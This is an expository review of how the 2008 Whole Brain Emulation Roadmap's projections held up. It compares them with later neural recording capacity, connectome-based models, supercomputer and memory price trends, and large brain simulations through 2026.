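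That argument does not cover the main current uses of recordings, which are to learn how neurons of a given structure behave and to check whether a model behaves as the real brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom left these tasks to the "low-level understanding of neuroscience" that would support the roadmap's three capabilities, and they included electrical measurements in one milestone, a complete inventory of a small nervous system. They did not estimate how much recording an emulation would need or how fast the technology would improve. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording one of their three core capabilities, alongside mapping structure and running the model.

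The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown greatly since 2008, as their figures show:

| Method | Neurons recorded at once, about 2008 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | a few hundred | several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | a few thousand | about a million in mouse cortex, and most of a larval zebrafish's brain |
| Voltage imaging | hundreds | tens of thousands |

Electrodes time individual spikes to within a millisecond but sample only the cells near them. Calcium imaging covers far more cells but is slow, typically 1 to 30 images a second, and misses many spikes. Voltage imaging, which uses dyes or proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, is fast enough to show spikes, though recordings are still short.

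Zanichelli and colleagues compare recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful samples per neuron per second, capped at 200. By this measure, recording capacity has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. A whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would need 14 billion samples a second. Recording a million neurons at 1 to 30 samples a second gives 1 million to 30 million, which is roughly 500 to 14,000 times too few. At the past rate, closing this gap would take another 23 to 35 years. The trend may well not last that long, because light cannot reach the deeper parts of a mouse's brain.

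No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once with single-spike precision. Researchers have recorded about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, but too slowly to resolve individual spikes. Most recordings last minutes or hours.

Maps of structure don't face the same limits, since microscopes can image preserved tissue over a long period. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete maps of large brains to become possible while recordings of the same brains remain partial. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring function from structure, which they describe as an unsolved challenge.

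### What models can predict already

Predicting a neuron's behaviour from a scan of its structure is still an unsolved problem in general, but models built on wiring diagrams have had some success in particular circuits. Simulations based on the fly connectome have predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming, and a model based on partial wiring of the zebrafish has reproduced activity in the system that holds the eyes steady. So wiring and a rough idea of which connections excite and which inhibit can be enough to model some behaviours. These results are much weaker evidence that the same approach would work for an entire brain, where small errors in many connections can add up and neuromodulators change the state of whole regions.

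Accurate short-term predictions of neural activity also do not show that a connectome-based model has the right connection strengths and signs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who trained artificial neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms without using a wiring diagram. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, so a model can evidently make good short-term predictions without representing the causes of the activity. Correctly predicting the response to a stimulus the model was not fitted to is better evidence.

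Randi and colleagues measured spontaneous activity in worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Synapse counts alone predicted this poorly, and the anatomical model did somewhat better. The best predictions came from the responses they had measured by stimulating neurons, particularly when they drove a chosen set of six neurons in the simulation. This supports the case for stimulation experiments, though some of the advantage is unsurprising because measured responses reflect everything that affects how signals travel, including factors no one yet understands.

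### Learning the rules in small animals

Even if researchers can't record a whole human brain, they might be able to learn the rules that connect structure to function in smaller animals. Zanichelli and colleagues propose doing this in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record almost every neuron in an animal, stimulate neurons one at a time, and then scan the same animal's brain and label its proteins. They could use these data to train a model to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. They could then test the model on neurons left out of the training and apply it to larger brains for which they have only a scan.

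Sandberg and Bostrom had a similar idea in 2008. They suggested scanning a system whose function was already known and testing whether different methods of interpretation could recover that function. One of their milestones was to show that scan data are enough to deduce all the relevant functional properties at a given level of detail. Evidence from Zanichelli and colleagues suggests that nobody has reached this milestone, even for the worm.

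This is partly because the necessary data rarely come from one animal. Researchers have about ten connectomes of the worm and a large map of its responses to stimulation, but the map and the connectomes come from different individuals. The MICrONS volume does combine activity and wiring from the same mouse, but most of its neurons still need proofreading and it includes few molecular labels.

A model trained on small animals also has to work in large ones, and it may not transfer easily. Most of the worm's neurons do not appear to fire the all-or-none spikes that mammalian brains rely on, and the receiving side of its synapses contains about half as many kinds of protein as in mammals. The larval zebrafish may be a better animal to learn from, since it is a vertebrate and researchers can already record most of its brain. Several groups have imaged a whole larval brain at synaptic resolution,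 but proofreading is still under way. Rules learned from zebrafish would need testing in mouse tissue before anyone could rely on them for a human brain, because an error in a rule would affect every neuron it applied to.

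## Did computing power and memory become as cheap as projected?

Even with a complete scan and reliable rules for inferring function from structure, researchers would need a computer that could store and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and speed a model of a human brain would require, then extended past price trends to project the year when $1 million would buy such a machine. Price records and the speeds of real machines are enough to test the trends, but checking the memory and speed estimates requires looking at what simulations have needed since.

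### The projected dates

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible brain models by level of detail, from 1 (large functional modules) to 11 (quantum states). They concentrated on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is the spiking model, level 5 is the compartment model, and level 6 adds the concentrations of about a hundred metabolites in every compartment. At level 3, each unit represents a population of neurons.

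| Level | What the computer stores | Memory (terabytes) | Speed for real time (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, populations | 10¹³ connections, 5 bytes each | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4, spiking | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5, compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 one-byte variables each | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6, metabolism | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 one-byte variables each | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |

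The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap estimates the computing speed an emulation needs by multiplying the number of simulated items by the operations each update takes and the number of updates per second. The usual measure of computing speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A compartment model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, so it requires 10²² FLOPS.

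For level 4, the same multiplication (10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations × 1,000 updates a second) gives 10¹⁹, ten times the 10¹⁸ printed in the roadmap. The comparisons below use the printed figure because the projected dates depend on it.

| Level | Memory for $1 million | Speed for $1 million, commodity trend | Speed for $1 million, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | already in 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
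| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |

Each date depends on a decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. The decade time for memory per dollar was 4.8 years. For speed per dollar, it was 6.4 years for commodity computers and 3.7 for supercomputers. A crash programme with $1 billion to spend would have a thousand times more money, which is three tenfold increases, so Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted three decade times from each date. This was 14.4 years for memory, 19.1 for commodity computers and 11.1 for supercomputers.

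### Where the trends came from

The memory trend and the commodity trend both rest on price lists that John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, had collected over decades. For ordinary computers the lists mostly gave speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than MIPS, so Sandberg and Bostrom stretched the 5.6 years to 6.4. Their formula, in 2007 dollars, was

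MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(*t* − 2007)/5.6)

where *t* is the year and an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. They also fitted floating-point speed per dollar directly, with fewer and noisier data, and got 7.7 years. That slower figure did not go into the projections.

The supercomputer trend had a weaker basis. It came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest machines published twice a year, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the list has no prices. They found that the machines' speed had grown tenfold every 3.7 years and used the same number for speed per dollar. The two rates are equal only if the machines do not become more expensive. They themselves pointed out that part of the growth came from putting more processors into each machine, and processors cost money. To fix the starting point they used Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that ran at 1.026 petaflops (a petaflop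 is 10¹⁵ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((*t* − 2008)/3.7)

### A supercomputer column that left out the price

The roadmap's supercomputer dates do not follow from this formula. In its table, $1 million buys 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, and a footnote cites Roadrunner as the evidence, but Roadrunner cost a hundred times as much. By the formula, $1 million bought about 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008 and would not buy 10¹⁵ until 2015, because each tenfold increase takes 3.7 years.

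All the other dates in the column also move about seven years later. Level 4 moves from 2019 to 2026, level 5 from 2033 to 2041, and level 6 from 2044 to 2052. The commodity dates match their formula at every level, so the error affects only the optimistic dates. Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have started the optimistic column from the fastest machine of 2008 and overlooked its price. The column's dates fit a budget of $100 million better than one of $1 million.

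The mistake is easiest to see with the larger budget. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 implies that $1 billion would have bought 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2008, whereas the formula gives 2015. Roadrunner, the fastest computer in the world in 2008, had about a thousandth of that speed and cost a tenth as much.

### How much faster the fastest machines became

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers (about 16 significant digits). Roadrunner led the list in June 2008. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS), according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). It kept the lead in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

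The top speed therefore grew about 2,100-fold in 18 years, or tenfold every 5.4 years. If it had kept growing tenfold every 3.7 years, the fastest computer in June 2026 would have run at about 75 exaflops, 34 times LineShine's speed.

On the old trend, a machine would have reached one exaflop in 2019, but none did until 2022 at the earliest. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) describes Germany's JUPITER as the fourth exaflop machine and the first outside the United States, so the first three were American. The first of these would have gone straight to the top of the TOP500 list, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) notes that a non-American machine led the list until 2022, the last to do so before LineShine.

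The 500th machine on the list fell much further behind its projection. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation project could count on a machine of that rank, which they priced at around $10 million. In 2008 the 500th machine ran at 9 teraflops (9×10¹² FLOPS), and at their rate of a tenfold increase every 3.92 years, it should have reached about 350 petaflops by 2026. (Their printed formula gives the speed in FLOPS, but its numbers make sense only in MFLOPS.) The 500th machine in November 2026 ran at 2.857 petaflops, about 120 times slower than projected.

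The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap warned that energy, cooling and space might slow the growth in the number of processors. In the past few years, another constraint has emerged. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 Top500 list of supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the combined speed of all 500 rose just 4.4% in six months, Tom's Hardware reported. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 27 years. The list's organisers blame the AI boom, because companies building AI data centres have been buying up memory and other components. According to ITPro's account of their analysis, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the growth in computing has therefore moved to machines that the Top500 was not designed to track.

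### Speed per dollar

Supercomputer prices are hard to find, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, but it is clear without them that the fast trend did not hold. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, entered the list in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflops. If speed per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years since Roadrunner, El Capitan would have cost about $6 million. The machine has 44,544 processors, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, so that budget would allow only about $140 for each, including its share of the cabinets, network and cooling.

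Each processor also has 128 gigabytes of memory. Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a blog post about one buyer's purchases, reports a lowest price of $1.41 a gigabyte, for ordinary memory in early 2025. At that price the memory alone would cost about $180 per processor, and El Capitan uses a more expensive kind.

The real decade time depends on what El Capitan cost. The table shows it for several possible prices, counting from Roadrunner at $100 million.

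| If El Capitan cost | FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 5.1 years |
| $300 million | 6.0 years |
| $600 million | 6.7 years |
| $1 billion | 7.4 years |

Even if El Capitan had cost only as much as Roadrunner, the decade time would be well above 3.7 years, and El Capitan very probably cost more. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a more recent $1 billion deal for two machines between the chip company AMD and El Capitan's owner, the US Department of Energy. That deal suggests El Capitan cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would put the decade time between 6 and 7.4 years, a range that includes the cautious figure of 6.4.

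The commodity formula can also be used to estimate price from speed. For a machine as fast as El Capitan, it gives about $1.2 billion in late 2024, in 2007 dollars. If El Capitan cost less than that, it did slightly better than the cautious commodity trend. This is a good result for a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to ordinary computers and extended by 17 years. They called the commodity trend a lower bound, and it turned out to be close to the actual trend.

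### Graphics processors and shorter numbers

Both trends leave out graphics processors, which Sandberg and Bostrom discuss in a footnote. These chips were designed for computer games, and by 2008 they could already do a lot of arithmetic per dollar. Some people claimed a price of about $0.20 per gigaflop (10⁹ FLOPS), but others disputed that this was a fair way to count. At that price, a dollar would have bought nearly 500 times as much speed as it did with Roadrunner. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that if emulation software could run on such chips, the gain could be several orders of magnitude.

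Supercomputer builders adopted these chips and similar ones. In November 2026, 291 of the 500 machines on the list had such specialised processors, called accelerators. Accelerators are fast partly because they can use numbers with fewer bits. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, needs far less circuitry than arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. AI models work well despite the lost precision, so chipmakers have devoted more and more of their designs to low-precision arithmetic.

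A machine's speed now depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops in a test that mixes high- and low-precision numbers, nearly ten times its Linpack score, according to Ferreira's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. LineShine, which has no accelerators, gains only a factor of 3.6. The gap is widest for Lux, the first of the two machines in AMD's deal, which runs at 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers but has a peak of 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 with 4-bit ones.

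In 8-bit terms, computing has become cheaper than the cautious trend projected. Even if Lux had cost the whole $1 billion, an exaflop of 8-bit speed would have cost $50 million, while the commodity formula gives about $320 million for late 2026. The comparison favors Lux a little, since its 20 exaflops is a theoretical peak. In 64-bit terms, Lux does worse than the trend. If it had cost only a tenth of the money, speed per dollar would have grown tenfold every 7.4 years since Roadrunner. If it had cost half, tenfold growth would have taken 10 years. Money that once bought 64-bit speed now goes into circuits for AI.

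How much an emulation could gain from short numbers is uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimates already assume them, with most of a model's variables stored in a single byte (8 bits). Arithmetic needs more precision than storage. Suppose a model records a neuron's voltage between −100 and +50 millivolts as one of 256 values, about 0.6 millivolts apart. If the voltage is rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond and the model updates it 10,000 times a second, each update should add 0.1 millivolts. The computer rounds this to zero every time, so the voltage never changes. A program can avoid the problem by keeping running totals in longer numbers and using short ones for connection strengths, but it then gets only part of the speed advertised for short numbers.

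### Memory at an eighth of a dollar

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory (DRAM) in 2019, or $0.125 a gigabyte. DRAM, unlike disk storage, lets a processor fetch data quickly. Their projected trend reaches less than half a cent a gigabyte by 2026.

Twelve years after the roadmap, Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, re-examined McCallum's price list. From 1957 to 2018 the price of DRAM fell tenfold every 5.1 years, close to the roadmap's figure of 4.8. But from 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes 14 years. A second set of prices, from a market research company, showed a fall of 12% a year, or tenfold in 18.5 years, though the two sets may share sources. Sandberg and Bostrom had measured the earlier trend correctly, but the decline slowed about two years after they published it.

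On the roadmap's trend, memory would have cost a little over $9 a gigabyte in 2010. If the price was on trend that year and then fell by 12% to 15% a year, it was between $2 and $3 in 2019, about 16 to 24 times the projection.

Later retail prices fit this estimate. Battle Penguin lists a memory kit bought in September 2025 at $2.69 a gigabyte. The $1.41 it lists for a February 2025 kit looks low, since the same blogger reports paying about $3.28 for similar memory in July 2024. By March 2026 the two kits cost $11.56 and $14.84 a gigabyte, roughly 3,000 times what the trend implied for that year.

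| | Price per gigabyte | Cost of 8,000 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected for 2019 | $0.125 | $1 million |
| Estimated for 2019 | $2–3 | $16–24 million |
| Retail, 2025 | $1.41–2.69 | $11–22 million |
| Retail, March 2026 | $11.56–14.84 | $92–119 million |

The later prices are in current dollars and the projection is in 2007 dollars. Correcting for inflation would shrink the gaps by perhaps a third, which matters little when they are factors of 20 or 3,000. Large buyers also do not pay retail prices. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's series, records the lowest consumer price each month, not what companies pay under contract.

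Sandberg and Bostrom argued that rough estimates of what a brain model needs were good enough, because a tenfold error would shift a projected date by only about five years. At the rate memory prices fell after 2010, the same error would shift it by 14 to 18 years.

### Why memory stopped getting cheaper

Memory makers used to cut the price of a gigabyte mainly by fitting more bits onto the same area of silicon, but that has become much harder. According to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the capacity of a single DRAM chip used to grow fourfold every three to six years. The 8-gigabit chip appeared in 2014, and the next fourfold step will have taken more than ten years. At these rates, the time for a tenfold increase in density rose from 5–10 years to more than 16, much like the time for a tenfold fall in price.

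The price of ordinary memory was still falling until recently. Ma and Patterson of Google found that a gigabyte of DDR4, a standard type, cost 54% as much in 2025 as in 2022. At that rate, the price would fall tenfold in about 11 years.

High-bandwidth memory, by contrast, has become more expensive. It consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor, which can supply data much faster than ordinary memory modules. Most AI accelerators use it, and so does El Capitan. Its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks and denser chips are harder to make. Makers sell it under confidential contracts, so its prices are estimates. The market research firm TrendForce expects the newest generation to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 a gigabyte,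 or $190 million to $350 million for 8,000 terabytes.

A shortage then came on top of the slower trend. Memory makers switched their newest production lines to server memory and high-bandwidth memory for AI, which left less capacity for everything else. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, and that TrendForce forecast another 55–60% for the next quarter, which would more than double the price in half a year. In August 2026 TechSpot (2026) cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that global memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024.

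The surge had not ended by late 2026. TrendForce expected prices to rise a further 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce forecast smaller increases in each quarter of 2027, which would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of the year than at its start. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

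Ma and Patterson believe ordinary DRAM will start getting cheaper again once the surge is over. If they are right, the shortage explains the prices of 2026 but does not change the long-run picture much. The slow decline in prices since 2010 changes it more, and that began well before the AI boom.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought exponential progress was less likely to end because of a physical limit than because of a weakening market, with lower demand, lower expectations or more expensive factories. Growth in memory density instead slowed for technical reasons, and excess demand later raised memory prices. Their worry that the market might steer computers in a direction less suitable for emulation was more accurate, although they were thinking of consumers who would give up speed for lower power use.

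### Has one machine met both requirements?

The roadmap projected that $1 billion would buy enough computing speed for a level 4 model between 2008, on the supercomputer trend, and 2023, on the commodity trend. The same budget should have bought enough memory by about 2005.

El Capitan exceeded the speed requirement by some margin in November 2024. By Lockwood's count, it has 11,136 nodes with 512 gigabytes of memory each, or about 5,700 terabytes in all. That is 71% of the 8,000 terabytes a level 4 model needs and 57% of what level 5 needs. The older American machines, Frontier and Aurora, pair their accelerators with ordinary processors that have their own memory, so their total may already exceed 8,000 terabytes. But part of the model would then have to use ordinary memory, which is slower than high-bandwidth memory.

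The cautious date was about right. On the commodity trend, $1 billion would have bought El Capitan's speed in early 2025, a few months after the machine appeared. The optimistic date was too early by 14 years or more, and the misplaced price accounts for about seven of those years.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a large computer would be able to hold a full human model in working memory within the foreseeable future, and that running it in real time would be the more serious problem. The memory expectation has nearly come true, but on machines built for AI, memory is now a harder requirement than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power.

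New machines such as Lux have far more computing power relative to memory than level 4 needs. Lux has more than 4,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 200 of them would supply a peak of 10¹⁸ FLOPS, enough for level 4 as printed in the roadmap. Holding the model in memory would take nearly 28,000, and most of their computing capacity would go unused. The price of memory therefore now matters more for level 4 than the price of FLOPS, and the trend in memory prices is the one that broke down most.

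### Getting data out of memory

A processor also has to read the memory fast enough. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that updating everything in memory would take longer and longer, because the time to fetch an item had improved tenfold only every 19 years, far more slowly than capacity. They suggested that an emulation might have to run on many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones. Supercomputer designers have taken this approach, and El Capitan, for example, has 44,544 processors.

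Memory speed has not kept up with processor speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's graphics processors in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but the rate at which they can read memory rose only 17-fold. A more direct test is how long it takes to read a full stack of high-bandwidth memory once. Ma and Patterson give figures for six generations of this memory, and dividing a stack's capacity by its reading speed gives the time.

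| Generation | Year | Largest stack (gibibytes) | Reading speed (gigabytes a second) | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 4 | 128 | 34 milliseconds |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 307 | 28 milliseconds |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 24 | 461 | 56 milliseconds |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 24 | 819 | 31 milliseconds |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 48 | 1,254 | 41 milliseconds |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 64 | 2,048 | 34 milliseconds |

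A memory stack from 2026 takes as long to read in full as one from 2013. The level 4 projection assumes that the computer updates every connection 1,000 times a second. El Capitan's stacks are smaller than the largest of their generation. If each layer holds 2 gibibytes, the machine can read its whole memory about 50 times a second. A level 4 model that filled this memory would then run at least 20 times slower than real time, despite the machine's rated speed of more than 10¹⁸ FLOPS. A program that accesses only the synapses where a spike has just arrived can avoid most of this reading.

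The Top500's organisers also rank supercomputers by HPCG, a test that spends much of its time fetching scattered data from memory. El Capitan scores 17.41 petaflops on HPCG and LineShine scores 22, about 1% of their Linpack scores. A brain simulation also fetches scattered data, because a neuron's targets can lie anywhere in the brain, so the Linpack speeds in the roadmap's projections overstate how fast a computer would run such a simulation.

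### Power, heat and the higher levels

The projections for level 5 depend on the trends lasting far longer. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main problem for highly parallel computers after another 10 to 20 years and put the ceiling for conventional technology between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. Level 5 needs 10²², ten times the upper end. Sandberg and Bostrom's tables still extend the trends to 2111 without any slowdown, when $1 million would buy 10⁴³ FLOPS. They argued that computers had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without a break in the trend, and they listed eight possible successors to today's chips, including superconducting circuits, optical computing and mechanical logic made of tiny rods.

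None of the eight has replaced silicon. All five exaflop machines use conventional chips, and the most energy-efficient, JUPITER, draws 15.79 megawatts at one exaflop. At that efficiency, a 10²² FLOPS machine would draw about 158 gigawatts, the output of well over a hundred large nuclear reactors. Lower-precision arithmetic would cut this figure considerably, but how much depends on how much precision a compartment model can give up.

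DeBenedictis also thought conventional technology could eventually deliver 5 to 8 teraflops per dollar spent each year, counting both electricity and a share of the purchase price. El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts, which costs about $26 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even without counting its purchase price, it therefore delivers only about 0.07 teraflops per dollar per year, about one-seventieth of the low end of that range.

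## Have simulations reached the projected size and speed?

A computer that can store a brain model and do its arithmetic may still run it very slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore reviewed the largest neural simulations of their time and compared them by slowdown factor, the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

### Simulations before 2008

Three runs covered most of the range.

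| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical minicolumns, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | six compartments | 5,942 |
| Network on a 4,096-processor Blue Gene, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | simple spiking unit | 10 |
| Network the size of a human brain, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | simple spiking unit | 4.2 million |

Eugene Izhikevich ran the largest of these simulations on 27 processors, and each simulated second took 50 days. That is 4.3 million seconds, slightly more than the printed slowdown. A cluster that small could not have stored 1,000 trillion connections, so his program calculated each neuron's connections from a formula whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom called this model "rather ill suited for brain emulation", since a real brain's connections have to come from a scan.

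The 2008 roadmap concluded that computers could already simulate the brains of insects and snails with compartment models, and that small mammalian brains "appear computationally within reach". It also predicted that early emulations would probably run close to real time. Most of the simulations it reviewed ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain, but it attributed this to researchers usually building the largest model their machine could hold and accepting a long wait for a few seconds of simulated activity.

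### The largest runs since

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) described the first run in the table below with as many neurons as a human brain, and compared it with earlier runs. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) doubled the number of synapses, using the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The table also includes a macaque model from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) and a mouse cortex that American and Japanese researchers simulated in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

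| Run | Model of each neuron | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2010s | spiking unit of an IBM chip | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | statistics, from macaque anatomy |
| Cortex model, 2010s | simple spiking unit | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 | rule based on distance between neurons |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | simple spiking unit | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 | statistics, from human MRI and PET scans |
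| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | simple spiking unit | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 | statistics, from macaque anatomy |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | many compartments | over 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | about 32 | statistics, from cell and connectivity atlases |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | simple spiking unit | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not stated | statistics, from human MRI scans |

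None of these models used wiring from a scan that shows synapses. MRI shows roughly how strongly one small block of brain tissue connects to another, and the programs drew individual connections at random to match those strengths.

The Digital Twin Brain ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and 119 times slower at 30 spikes a second. Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but do not state in the text how many seconds of brain activity that covered. Golosio and colleagues also simulated a randomly wired network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors. They estimate that JUPITER, Germany's exaflop machine, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex, but they have not run a model of that size.

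Researchers have matched the number of neurons in the roadmap's spiking model (level 4) but not its number of connections. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron, while the Digital Twin Brain has about 560 and CerebroSim about 1,160. CerebroSim has about as many synapses as a real brain if the human total is 100 trillion, as Feng and colleagues report, but too few if it is 1,000 trillion, the figure given by both Lu and colleagues and the roadmap.

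### How fast has speed improved?

The roadmap recommends tracking the number of synaptic updates a computer performs each second. One way to calculate this is to multiply a model's number of synapses by its average firing rate and divide by how many times slower than real time it runs. The 2007 Blue Gene run, at 1 spike a second per neuron, delivered about 5 billion spikes to synapses each second. The Digital Twin Brain delivered about 5 trillion at its lowest firing rate and 12 trillion at its highest. The rate rose 1,000-fold to 2,400-fold in 16 years, or tenfold roughly every five years.

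The fastest supercomputers gained speed at about the same rate, tenfold every 5.4 years. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption, which they called conservative, that models would grow only as fast as computers did. However, two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and they simulated different things. The 2007 model adjusted the strength of its synapses as it ran, while the equations of the Digital Twin Brain include no such learning.

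The mouse cortex run is the best comparison for models with compartments. Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions, each neuron a branching tree of compartments with their own ion flows and voltages. The reported speed, about 32 times slower than real time, comes from a personal blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so it needs some caution. The model has less than half as many neurons as the 2006 minicolumn run and more than twice as many synapses, and if the blog's figure is right, it runs nearly 190 times faster.

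The claim about small mammals was right for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of spiking units needs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single current graphics processor is fast enough but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven could hold the model. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the roadmap's level 4 figures scale down to 10¹⁵ FLOPS and 8 terabytes. Those figures were therefore pessimistic. The claim has held up less well for models with detailed neurons. A simulation of the mouse cortex alone occupied more than 90% of Fugaku, and the cortex contains only about a seventh of the mouse brain's neurons.

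Human-scale simulations have not reached the expected near-real-time speed. At a slowdown of 65 times, simulating one day would take more than two months. Some smaller, more regular networks have run in real time. Lu and colleagues list a cat-sized model of the cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that simulated one second in 0.78 seconds. The cerebellum repeats the same layered circuit throughout, so it is easier to divide among processors than the cortex. A human-sized cerebellum model with 68 billion neurons ran 416 times slower than real time on the K computer.

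### How much computing does one synapse need?

The roadmap's projection for a compartment model (level 5) amounts to 10⁷ FLOPS per compartment. This assumes 1,000 operations per update, but the roadmap's table lists them as 1,000 operations per millisecond. The table's figure is close to Izhikevich's estimate, cited elsewhere in the roadmap, that a neuron modelled with ion channels requires 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. At 1,000 operations per millisecond, each compartment should need about 10⁶ FLOPS and the whole brain 10²¹, a tenth of the projection.

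In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom made the opposite mistake. They multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ compartments per neuron and by 1,200 operations, and reported 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOPS. The 1,200 operations cover only one millisecond, so the model needs 1,000 times as many FLOPS, or 1.2×10²¹. With both mistakes corrected, the table and the appendix agree. The appendix also gives the memory requirement as about 10²⁸ bits, but at 14 bytes per compartment the model needs only about 10¹⁷.

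Figures from actual runs are closer to the uncorrected 10⁷. The roadmap gives the 2006 minicolumn run as 1,045 FLOPS per synapse, which is the computer's rated speed divided by the number of synapses. The run was 5,942 times slower than real time, so real-time speed would have needed about 6 million FLOPS per synapse. For the mouse cortex, Feng and colleagues cite an estimated working speed of 7.31 petaflops. Multiplying that by the 32-fold slowdown and dividing by 26 billion synapses gives 9 million. The roadmap assumed about as many compartments as synapses, so its level 5 allowance looks realistic, though partly by luck.

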